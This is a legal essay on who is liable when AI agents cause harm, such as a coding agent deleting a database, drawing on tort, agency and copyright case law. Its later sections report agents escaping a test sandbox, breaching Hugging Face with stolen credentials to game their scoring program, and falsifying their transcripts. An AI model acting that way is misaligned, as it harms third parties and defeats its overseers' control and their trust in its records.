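The California Supreme Court reached the same result on harder facts in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014). A teenage employee of a California franchisee said that a supervisor had sexually harassed her. Domino's prescribed much of how the restaurant worked, and one of its representatives had told the owner to get rid of the supervisor. The court held, by four votes to three, that Domino's was not liable because it had not kept or assumed a general right to control hiring, supervision, discipline and similar daily matters. The majority reasoned that influence backed by the power to end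 a franchise was not enough, much as the Ninth Circuit had reasoned about the card networks.

Franchisors do not always win. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), a customer bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. McDonald's required precise methods for handling and preparing food and sent inspectors to check that they were followed. The Oregon Court of Appeals held that a jury could find that McDonald's had the right to control food preparation, the part of the business that had gone wrong.

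So the outcome for a developer may depend on how a court describes the part of the business that caused the harm. If the choice of a delete command caused it, the developer's position resembles McDonald's, because its model produced the command and its training influenced the choice. The developer is arguably in a worse position, since McDonald's did not make the burger itself. If the harm happened because a program ran the command with an overly powerful token and without asking anyone, the developer's position resembles Arby's. The second description seems more accurate for an isolated mistake, because the same command would have been right in many other programming jobs and did no harm until the deployer's program ran it with the firm's credentials.

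### One worker, two masters

Courts apply separate rules when one business borrows another's worker. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a stevedore, a contractor who was loading a ship, and charged him by the quantity hoisted. The stevedore's foreman gave the signals for raising and lowering the loads. The operator lowered one without waiting for the signal and injured a longshoreman. The US Supreme Court held that the operator was still Standard Oil's servant, because the signals were part of the cooperation the work required and did not transfer control over how he ran the winch.

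The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who injured a man while working for the hirers. The hirers could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane, and he testified, "I take no orders from anybody." The harbour authority was liable even though its contract described the driver as the hirers' servant.

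These two cases support developer liability better than any of the franchise cases do. The small firm told the agent what to do, and the model chose the commands, much as the crane driver chose the levers. Yao makes the same distinction between the "what" and the "how". On this view, selling access to a capable model is like hiring out a crane with a driver, while selling a tool that suggests code is like hiring out only the crane.

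The analogy assumes an employment relationship that a court would first have to establish. Nobody doubted that the winch operator and the crane driver were employees of the businesses that supplied them, and the dispute was only about whether they had temporarily changed employers. A model has no employer to start with. Desai and Riedl object more generally that software cannot enter into a consensual relationship, so agency law can inform the design of AI agents only by analogy. If a model is simply a tool, it is like the crane rather than the driver, and a court should look at who made it and who operated it.

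Two employers can also be liable for the same worker's negligence. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate flooded an English factory when he crawled through ducting and broke a sprinkler. Supervisors from two companies were both entitled to stop him. The Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable and divided the loss equally. American courts have traditionally looked for a single responsible employer, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* recommends placing liability on the employer in the better position to prevent the injury. For AI agents, that approach would lead a court to compare how much practical power each party had over the particular act.

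### User or developer?

The user has a good claim to be the controlling party because it decides what an agent can damage. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian asks an agent to buy works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million. The purchase fails because it exceeds her credit card limit, which caps what the agent can spend.

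Businesses that receive requests from agents also have some control, because they can often refuse them, as the credit card company did when it stopped the purchase. In the deletion case, the host of the outside company's database could have required a second confirmation before deleting it. Desai and Riedl rely heavily on such safeguards, which suit shopping better than programming because a bank can see that a price is above a limit, while a database has little basis for refusing a valid command sent with a valid token.

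However, Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, or to change how it works if they find one. The small firm can withhold a token, but it cannot make the model less likely to use one it comes across.

That inclination comes partly from the developer. Desai and Riedl describe how developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. People then rate the model's replies, and the developer trains a separate program to predict those ratings and uses its predictions to make highly rated replies more likely. A developer that learns that its model tends to delete databases can train it to do so less often and release the new version to all its customers, which no user or deployer can do.

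Some evidence suggests that training affects what agents do. Desai and Riedl cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which participants tried to provoke OpenClaw agents into harmful acts. They often succeeded, but sometimes only with considerable effort, and some attempts failed. Because the participants were acting maliciously, the study provides little evidence of how often agents do harm during honest work. Desai and Riedl also quote Anthropic's figure that its model succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. A failed task is usually harmless, but a developer that cannot make its model succeed every time also cannot be sure of preventing every bad command.

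A developer can change how its model tends to behave without directing what an agent does on a particular job. A driving school influences how its pupils drive and could improve its lessons, but it is not vicariously liable when one of them runs a red light. A developer that provides its model through an API is more involved, because its computers produce each command. But it still has much more control over the agent's general behaviour than over any particular job, and vicarious liability depends on the particular job. Its influence over general behaviour is a more natural basis for a claim that it trained the model carelessly or sold a defective product.

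Scholars assign control to different parties, partly because they mean different things by it. Gabison and Xian treat whoever delegates the task, such as a radiologist who asks an agent to interpret a scan, as the principal. They assume this principal has enough control to be vicariously liable, but whether it does is disputed. They also expect software providers to be liable in most cases, through product liability or negligence. For a platform that brings together agents from several providers, they think liability depends on how much control the platform exercises, for instance by monitoring the agents' behaviour.

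Desai and Riedl look at whose instructions the model follows. In the version of OpenAI's Model Spec that they examine, the platform's instructions outrank the deployer's, which outrank the user's. They conclude that an agent that puts the deployer's hidden instructions ahead of its user's wishes is legally the deployer's agent. The argument is persuasive when the deployer's instructions caused the harm, for example by telling the agent to steer a customer to a more expensive seller. It is less relevant to the deletion, which neither the deployer nor the firm wanted. Desai and Riedl want the companies behind AI agents to be responsible for their products, but they do not specify how those companies should share a loss.

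Kolt would replace the traditional test by asking which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. He worries that a business could escape liability under a test based only on control by choosing not to control its agent. To judge the ability to prevent harm, he would look at each party's access to information, such as safety test results, and its power to change the agent's design or operation. In the deletion case, these factors point to different parties, because the developer has the test results and the firm knows who owns each database. The question about resources would nearly always favour making the developer pay. Greater resources may be a good reason to do so, but they don't show that the developer had any control.

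### The deleted database under each arrangement

If the deployer used an API and the developer kept records, the developer had the right to close the account and the technical means to withhold the reply. It still should not ordinarily count as the controlling party, because nothing it received distinguished this deletion from a routine one. That could change if the text had contained a clear warning, such as a tool result showing that the server belonged to the outside company. Under *Napster*, a developer whose filters could have detected that warning would struggle to argue that it could not have stopped the deletion.

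The deployer and the firm both had more control than the model developer. The deployer could have made its program require confirmation before deleting anything, and the firm could have kept the token away from the agent. An American court might pick one of them, while an English court could follow *Viasystems* and treat both as masters. If the English court divided the loss equally, each would owe $25,000, but the outside company could claim the full $50,000 from either. Since the firm has only $5,000, the deployer would pay $45,000.

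Zero data retention weakens the case against the developer only slightly, because its filters still run and detecting a deletion made with a single command does not require a long history. The developer mainly loses the ability to recognize a deployer whose agents repeatedly make the same mistake. If a cloud company resells the model, the contractual right to cut off a customer may belong to that company, which would also reduce the developer's legal right to supervise.

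A developer that hosts the agent has a much weaker defence. It runs the loop, can see each step and can require approval before the agent does anything irreversible. Unlike Arby's, it operates the part of the business that went wrong, so it would probably satisfy the control test. The firm may share the liability because it chose the task and handed over the token. A term like the one OpenAI applies to its Dots agents might let the developer recover money from the firm, but it would not defeat the outside company's claim, just as the clause in *Mersey Docks* did not protect the harbour authority.

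A developer that releases open weights fails the test because, although its licence may give it the right to object to some uses, it cannot see the command or stop it. In *Grokster* in 2004, the Ninth Circuit held that distributors of file-sharing software were not vicariously liable, partly because they could not block individual users. The Supreme Court later set that judgment aside on other grounds, so it is persuasive at most. The deployer and the firm have control. If the deployer rents its computers, their owner could switch them off, but it does not normally read what the model produces, and under *Napster* it would have very little to police.

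## Does a developer benefit directly from a harmful act when it is paid by use?

Under the copyright test, a developer that could have stopped a harmful act is liable only if it also profited directly from that act. Most developers charge by the token, so they earn money from everything an agent does, including its mistakes. Whether that income counts depends on what courts mean by "direct".

### From a percentage to a cause

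H. L. Green took a share of every record its licensee sold, pirated or not, so it clearly benefited from the pirated sales. After *Fonovisa*, where counterfeits brought paying visitors to a flea market, courts needed a way to distinguish customers drawn by the infringing goods from customers drawn by the business in general.

*Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) concerned short stories by Harlan Ellison that Robertson had scanned and posted to a newsgroup, an early online discussion board, where people traded unauthorized copies of famous authors' work. America Online (AOL) gave its subscribers access to the newsgroup and stored its postings for 14 days. The Ninth Circuit held that AOL benefited directly only if the pirated material was a draw for subscribers and not merely an added benefit, although the draw did not have to be substantial. Ellison's vicarious liability claim failed because he had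 no evidence that anyone had joined AOL or stayed with it for the pirated stories, or had left after AOL blocked the newsgroup.

The law firm Fenwick concluded in its *Copyright Alert* that the Ninth Circuit's cases no longer contained any coherent distinction between direct and indirect benefit. It added that plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and that requirement has since decided the important cases. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the photograph publisher's claim because it had not shown a causal link between the infringement and a financial benefit to Giganews. According to *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* by the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, the decision means that the plaintiff's own works must have attracted the customers, and it is not enough that the service was full of pirated material that many people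 wanted.

The Fourth Circuit gave the fullest reasoning in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), which cleared the internet provider Cox of vicarious liability. Judge Rushing wrote that the central question was whether the copyright infringement financially benefited the defendant, either by drawing customers to the service or by leading them to pay more for it. The benefit need not be a commission. In an earlier case, a property owner was liable after a closely related company used copyrighted architectural drawings without permission, because the owner gained from any increase in the project's value.

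The trial judge had found a direct benefit in Cox's reluctance to lose paying customers. In one internal note, someone at Cox predicted that a subscriber would "likely fail again" but proposed giving him another chance, adding that he paid $317.63 a month. Rushing did not think this was enough, because Cox would have collected the same fees if every subscriber had stopped infringing, so the money was profit from selling internet access.

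Sony also argued that piracy must have attracted customers, since file-sharing made up about 13 percent of Cox's traffic and more than 99 percent of that file-sharing was infringing. Rushing answered that people need the internet for many reasons, and that nobody had shown that subscribers chose Cox over a competitor because it was lenient. Finally, Sony argued that infringement led customers to pay Cox more. Cox charged more for larger data allowances, and residential subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid more on average than those with one or two. But households also buy faster connections to stream films, play games or serve several people at once, and Sony's own expert did not claim to know why any customer had paid more.

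However, the Fourth Circuit accepted that a flat fee can count as a direct benefit if the value of the service lies in access to infringing material. Napster is the standard example, because more pirated music attracted more users and its future revenue depended on how many it had.

Sony asked the Supreme Court to decide whether profit from the wider business in which infringement takes place is enough to meet the benefit test. The Court denied the petition on June 30, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc.* The U.S. Department of Justice had advised the Court in May 2025 not to take the case. It compared Cox to a landlord who keeps an infringing tenant to avoid losing the rent, and who therefore has an interest in the rent but not in the infringement. The Department also denied that the appeals courts disagree about the benefit test, whereas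 the Copyright Alliance believes that *Giganews* conflicts with decisions elsewhere. Each position has some support, since every court requires a causal link but some require a much closer one than others.

### How different prices would apply to the deleted database

Suppose the small firm's programming job uses two million tokens and the developer charges an average of $10 per million. The developer earns $20 whether or not the agent deletes the outside company's database. The charge resembles Green's percentage because it rises with every use, harmful or harmless. But Green earned its percentage on the sale of the pirated record, which was itself the infringement, while the developer earns its $20 on a job that is almost entirely lawful.

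A plaintiff could look for smaller sums. If the delete command and its result took up 200 tokens, the developer earned a fifth of a cent from them. If the agent then used another 500,000 tokens trying to recover the data, the developer earned $5 that it would not have received without the deletion. On a literal reading of the causal test, that $5 is a direct benefit, and its small size is a weak defence under *Ellison*. The developer's better answer is that nobody bought its model to have databases deleted and repaired, so the deletion was not a draw for customers.

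Charging by the token can even make careless work less profitable. If a careful agent would have spent an extra 100,000 tokens finding out who owned the database, the developer lost $1 because its model did not check. Under a flat subscription the effect is reversed, because the fee stays the same while the developer's computing costs fall. At a cost of $2 per million tokens, skipping the check saves the developer 20 cents. Savings can matter in law, and the trial judge in Cox's case told the jury that it could consider the expenses Cox had saved because of the infringement when it set the damages. Still, 20 cents hardly explains why a developer would tolerate deletions, and apart from the savings a flat subscription is very close to Cox's monthly fee. A subscription that charges more for heavier use is even closer, and there a plaintiff would have to show that customers moved up a tier in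 order to do the harmful thing.

A developer receives no fee from users on a free tier, but Napster shows that it can still benefit from a wrong that attracts more users. An accidental deletion does not attract users, so the developer does not benefit from it in this way.

Revenue sharing is riskier for the developer than payment by use. Suppose a deployer runs an agent that designs and sells posters, and pays the developer 10 percent of its sales. If the agent sells $1,000 worth of copied artwork, the developer receives $100 directly from the infringing sales, which puts it in almost exactly Green's position. The same contract would make little difference in the deletion case. If the firm pays the deployer $50 for the programming job, the developer receives $5 whether or not the deletion occurs.

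Some customers pay for an agent only when it succeeds. Suppose the deployer collects its $50 only if the finished software passes a set of tests, and the agent gets it to pass by deleting a database that was in the way. The deployer then earns $50 because of the deletion, which is a much stronger case of direct benefit than any of the others. A developer that charges by the token still earns $20 whether or not the software passes. Outcome-based pricing therefore exposes whoever uses it to liability, and that may be a deployer with no control over how the model was trained.

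### When the wrong brings in customers

Some people choose a model because it will do what others refuse. Suppose 1,000 customers leave a rival for a developer whose model copies protected songs into videos on request, and each pays $20 a month. The developer earns $20,000 a month because of the infringement. Charging a flat fee would not protect the developer, since the value of the service to these customers lies in infringing.

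Proving this would take evidence that neither Ellison nor Sony had, such as a rise in subscriptions after a rival started refusing more requests, or a rise in cancellations after the developer did so itself. The developer holds those figures, so a plaintiff would probably have to sue before seeing them. Advertising is easier to find, and a developer that advertises that its model never refuses may also supply evidence of the intent that contributory liability requires.

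The benefit is less obvious when an agent takes shortcuts. Suppose two coding agents cost the same, but one asks a programmer to approve every deletion, which takes half an hour of her time per job, worth $30. Firms may well prefer the agent that never asks. There is precedent for treating such a saving as a benefit. In *Aimster* (2003), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a dance hall could gain by hiring infringing bands, which can charge less because they do not pay royalties.

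In that example, though, the dance hall is the buyer, so its counterpart is the small firm, which saves the $30. The deployer also gains if the missing approval step wins it customers. The developer gains only if the model itself makes the agent quick and people choose it for that reason.

The outside company would also have to connect the saving to its own loss. The firm saves $30 on every job, and nearly all of those jobs cause no damage. The company could argue that the carelessness itself was the wrong, so any money saved by it is profit from the wrong. The defendants would reply that skipping a check is not a tort until it injures someone, and that the Fourth Circuit required profit from the particular acts the plaintiff is suing over. If a court adopted the strict reading of *Giganews*, the company would need to show that somebody gained from the loss of its database, which is nearly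 impossible when the loss was an accident.

### Is profit a good reason to make someone pay?

The Fourth Circuit decided in Cox's favour on the benefit test alone and never reached the question of control. Used this way, the test limits liability by excluding defendants who could have stopped a wrong but had no stake in it. The limit is sensible because a business that earns money from a wrong is tempted to let it continue, and liability removes the temptation. This reasoning fits a developer whose model attracts pirates, but it fits accidental deletions badly because a developer that tolerates them has little to gain and may lose the customer.

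Judges defend employers' liability with the broader argument that whoever takes the profits of an activity should bear its losses, and this argument has now entered the debate about AI agents. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community, whom the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened between March and May 2026. The group thought that when everyone takes proper precautions and an agent still does harm that nobody anticipated, it might be relevant to consider how far the allocation of risk reflects the distribution of benefits among the businesses and people involved.

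The suggestion is tentative. The group made no policy recommendations, and its members included people who work for OpenAI, Google and Meta. The factors it then listed were disclosures, disclaimers and insurance, none of which measures who benefits.

Dividing the loss according to what each party gained can leave the user owing most of it. Suppose the firm paid $50 for a job that a human programmer would have done for $500. The firm gains $450, the deployer keeps $30 and the developer receives $20. (The two companies' shares would be smaller after their costs.) If the $50,000 loss were divided in proportion to these gains, the firm would owe 90 percent of it, or $45,000, the deployer $3,000 and the developer $2,000. The firm has only $5,000, so the outside company would collect $10,000. Anyone who expects the profit argument to place the loss on the developer has to explain why the user's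 savings should not count.

One reply is that the developer also earns its $20 on many other jobs. If one job in a million ends in a $50,000 loss, an extra five cents on each bill would cover all the losses. If one job in ten thousand does, the developer would have to add $5, and some customers would go elsewhere. This is a good argument, but it rests on the developer's ability to spread losses, which an insured deployer may also have. It would apply equally to a developer that made no profit.

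Another difficulty is that every supplier profits from the harmful job, including the electricity company and the makers of the developer's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that holding Cox contributorily liable could threaten even an electric utility that went on serving a customer who had broken the law. A rule based on profit would need another condition, such as control, to exempt these suppliers, and that condition would then mostly determine who is liable.

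Finally, much of the benefit may go to people outside the transaction. Cheaper programming can mean cheaper software for everyone, and suppliers that capture a small part of the gain but bear all of the losses may offer less than the public would want. IMDA's group counted innovation as a balancing factor for similar reasons, and some members feared that open-ended strict liability would keep firms out of certain markets. But the outside company's share of the public's gains would not cover the cost of a new database. If the public does benefit, that is an argument for spreading the loss widely, perhaps through insurance, rather than leaving it with a company that never used the agent.

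## Who is liable when an agent does something nobody asked for?

Control and profit matter only after a court has found a wrong. A courier company owes nothing if its driver hits a cyclist while driving carefully. When a coding agent deletes a stranger's database, it is not clear that anyone has committed a wrong.

The American Law Institute wrote in a 2006 comment to section 1.04 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the comment, if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other tool had failed. The comment was written long before language models, but later cases are consistent with it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 2022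 ruling that an AI system cannot be an inventor, and concludes that the law regards AI as "a mere instrument".

Treating the program as a tool works well when somebody wanted the harm. A user who tells an agent to break into a rival's server is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself. It works less well when nobody did. Suppose the small firm had employed a human programmer, and she had carelessly deleted the outside company's database. The firm, as her employer, would owe the $50,000. Even a careful programmer might make it liable, because trespass to another's property requires only that she meant to do what she did to it, and an honest mistake about who owned the database is no defence. (Courts disagree about how far this rule extends to data.)

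If the firm uses an agent instead, the failure is a tool's rather than an employee's, so the outside company has to show that the firm, the deployer or the developer was itself careless or supplied a defective product. If it cannot, it bears the whole $50,000, and the firm has reduced its legal exposure by replacing a person with a program.

Another risk is that whichever human was closest gets blamed. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang warn that the closest person can be blamed regardless of how much control they had. In the deletion case, that person is the employee who gave the agent its task.

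### Intent in hacking law

The gap is widest for wrongs that require a guilty state of mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A business that has lost at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under the Act, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. A victim who claims that a developer built its model badly must therefore sue on other legal grounds.

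The Act does cover some programs that go further than their authors wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had crashed computers across the early internet. Morris had not meant to do damage, but he was guilty because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. The small firm never meant its agent to enter anyone else's server, so the outside company cannot rely on *Morris*.

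Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The article mentions a case close to this, in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Knowingly making a false report is a crime in most states, but a company does not know a report is false if its model sends it without the staff's knowledge.

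Weil's remark describes what could happen, and it holds only if everyone involved also took reasonable care. He has since called for changes in the law, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). Rossini also sees important gaps, especially in the liability of model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026).

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on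 its own systems.

The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By May 26, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. Artifactory crashed on July 4, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took that copy offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

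Agents were on the internet again the next day, July 10. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new hidden message board. Agents then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including more credentials. They ran commands on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.

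METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even when they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

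The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded or what it planned to fix. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI was careful.

Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and user would be simple here, because OpenAI was all three. It trained the models, built the agents, set their tasks and ran them on its own computers. OpenAI could still blame the maker of Artifactory, whose product had unknown flaws, or the people who had left credentials exposed on the internet. But it is harder to establish a legal basis for OpenAI to owe anything.

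OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This apparent lack of intent makes a claim under the federal hacking law difficult. What the agents wrote in their reasoning does not solve the problem, because courts will often attribute a human employee's knowledge that she is breaking into another company's servers to her employer, but no such rule applies to a tool.

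A negligence claim is more promising. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The breach is therefore a poor example of a harm for which nobody could be liable. The same attack without the alerts in May, June and early July would be a better one.

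### The claims that followed

By the end of September, Hugging Face had not sued. The first claim over the breach came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that argues "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the complaint, which relies on California's computer crime law. That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it.

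The wording about causing access helps LASST because it can apply to a company that sets agents to work, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. By July 7, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had attacked Artifactory, and at least one team knew that some had reached the internet. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew before July 20 that agents were inside Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether knowing that agents tend to break out counts as knowingly causing them to break in somewhere else.

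LASST was not the victim, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. It is asking for injunctions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California also sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public, and of misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Neither accusation requires an agent to have committed a wrong, because the state is suing over OpenAI's own decision to test without adequate safeguards and over what it said about that testing.

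According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation and alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total only $200,000, but it could instead count each person OpenAI misled and reach a far larger sum. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if both suits succeed completely, Hugging Face may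 receive nothing, because neither plaintiff is claiming damages on its behalf.

### Holding the agent to a human standard

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose identifying wrongdoing by judging a program's conduct against objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by looking for intentions inside it. Courts already judge people this way in negligence cases. Ayres and Balkin's underlying principle is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

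This standard would settle the Hugging Face case quickly, since no reasonable security tester would use strangers' credentials to break into another company. The deletion case would depend on whether a careful programmer would have checked who owned the database. If so, the agent's failure to check would count as a wrong, and whoever it was working for would be liable.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises two objections to vicarious liability for artificial agents, which he calls the baseline problem and the "remedial black-hole problem". The name "baseline problem" fits the difficulty of choosing what to compare an agent with. Suppose agents wrongly destroy 100 databases in every million deletions, human programmers destroy 200, and 60 of the agents' mistakes are ones that no careful human would make, such as ignoring another company's name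 on the server. If damages are $50,000 per database, a court that judged every deletion by the human standard would order $3 million for those 60. A court that looked at the overall record would find that agents wrongly destroy half as many databases as people do, and might order nothing.

The human standard can also be too lenient. An agent may be able to check the ownership of a thousand databases in the time a person takes to check one, yet under this standard a court would excuse the agent for skipping a check that no human would have had time to make. A court could ask instead what a reasonable AI agent would have done. The outside company would then need evidence about how other models behave, which is expensive to gather and brings the case close to a product liability claim based on a safer design.

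An employer does not pay when an employee commits a wrong on a "frolic of his own", outside the scope of employment, but the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so under the same rule the victim would get nothing from anybody.

This could easily happen in a case like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wanted an accurate measure of its models' abilities, while the agents were trying to trick the program that measured them. An employee who broke into another company to deceive her own employer would arguably not be serving any of the employer's purposes, so the employer could escape liability. A court could avoid this result by ignoring the limits on scope of employment when the wrongdoer is software, but OpenAI would then be liable for more than it would be if a human employee had done the same thing. Ayres and Balkin's principle does not justify going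 that far, since it only rules out a lower duty.

Their standard also does not identify whose agent the software was. Even if the outside company proved that a reasonable programmer would never have deleted the database, the firm, the deployer and the developer could still argue over who employed the software.

Ramakrishnan prefers to build on negligence. He would let courts compensate economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. He would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, if a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary drive, a jury can infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong. Similarly, a victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

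This rule is the most convincing fix for a case like the Hugging Face breach, because the victim would not have to reconstruct a developer's testing programme from the outside. It would help less with the deleted database, because an isolated mistaken deletion hardly resembles a crime. The outside company would have to rely on expectations of safety instead, and how safe people can expect a coding agent to be is still unsettled. The rule is also mainly about developers, so it would bring the developer before a jury even if the real failure was that the firm had left a token within the agent's reach.

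### Using the agent's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, "operational agency", would leave the legal status of software unchanged and have courts examine three things about the system that caused the harm. The system's goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then graph how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems influenced one another, and use the graph to trace blame to people and companies.

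In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several helper agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, and the agent initiated the copying, so the ordinary tests for copyright liability may leave no one liable.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents plainly had a goal and wrote that their conduct was outside their task. That does not show that OpenAI shared the goal or foresaw the conduct. Those facts count against the company only if they can be traced to something it chose, such as training high persistence into the internal model that drove most of the attack. The safety features can be traced directly to OpenAI, but a court would hear that evidence in an ordinary negligence case anyway.

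An agent's transcripts may also be unreliable evidence of its intent. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of those it evaluated. A court that inferred intent from transcripts would be relying partly on what the agents had chosen to leave in them.

In the deletion case, operational agency would mostly help a court organize the facts. The agent was trying to finish a programming job, and the graph would show that the developer, the deployer and the firm had all shaped its safeguards. But operational agency would not determine whether the deployer owes 30 percent of the loss or 60 percent.

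### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. If an AI system allegedly harms someone, defendants who developed, modified or used it cannot argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.

LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, and concludes that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. That conclusion goes further than the law. AB 316 removes an excuse, but a plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim, and the computer crime law LASST relies on requires knowledge. OpenAI can deny that it knowingly caused the access without mentioning the agents' autonomy. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would do more by giving developers a duty to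 put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

AB 316 is more useful against the weaker argument that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. If the small firm left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to use the token. But the law applies to the developer, the deployer and the firm alike and does not say which of them is most responsible, so each can still blame the other two.

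## When are developers and users liable for their own carelessness or for a defective product?

Claims for carelessness or a defective product concern decisions people made before the deletion, such as how they tested the model, what the deployer's program could run without approval, and where the firm kept its access tokens. These claims do not require the software itself to have committed a wrong.

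### What reasonable care requires

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law will compensate. The duty does not depend on a contract between them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a man thrown from his car when a wheel collapsed won his case against Buick, although he had bought the car from a dealer.

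The outside company's claim may still fail at this stage, because American courts often reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss. The company can argue that the agent damaged its property by destroying its data, but courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage. In a 2003 insurance dispute, the Fourth Circuit held that a policy covering damage to tangible property did not cover lost data. Singapore's law raises a similar obstacle. The working group convened by IMDA thought that a business supplying an agent might not be close enough to the strangers it harms to owe them a duty, since otherwise it would owe one to the whole world.

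If a duty exists, the court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

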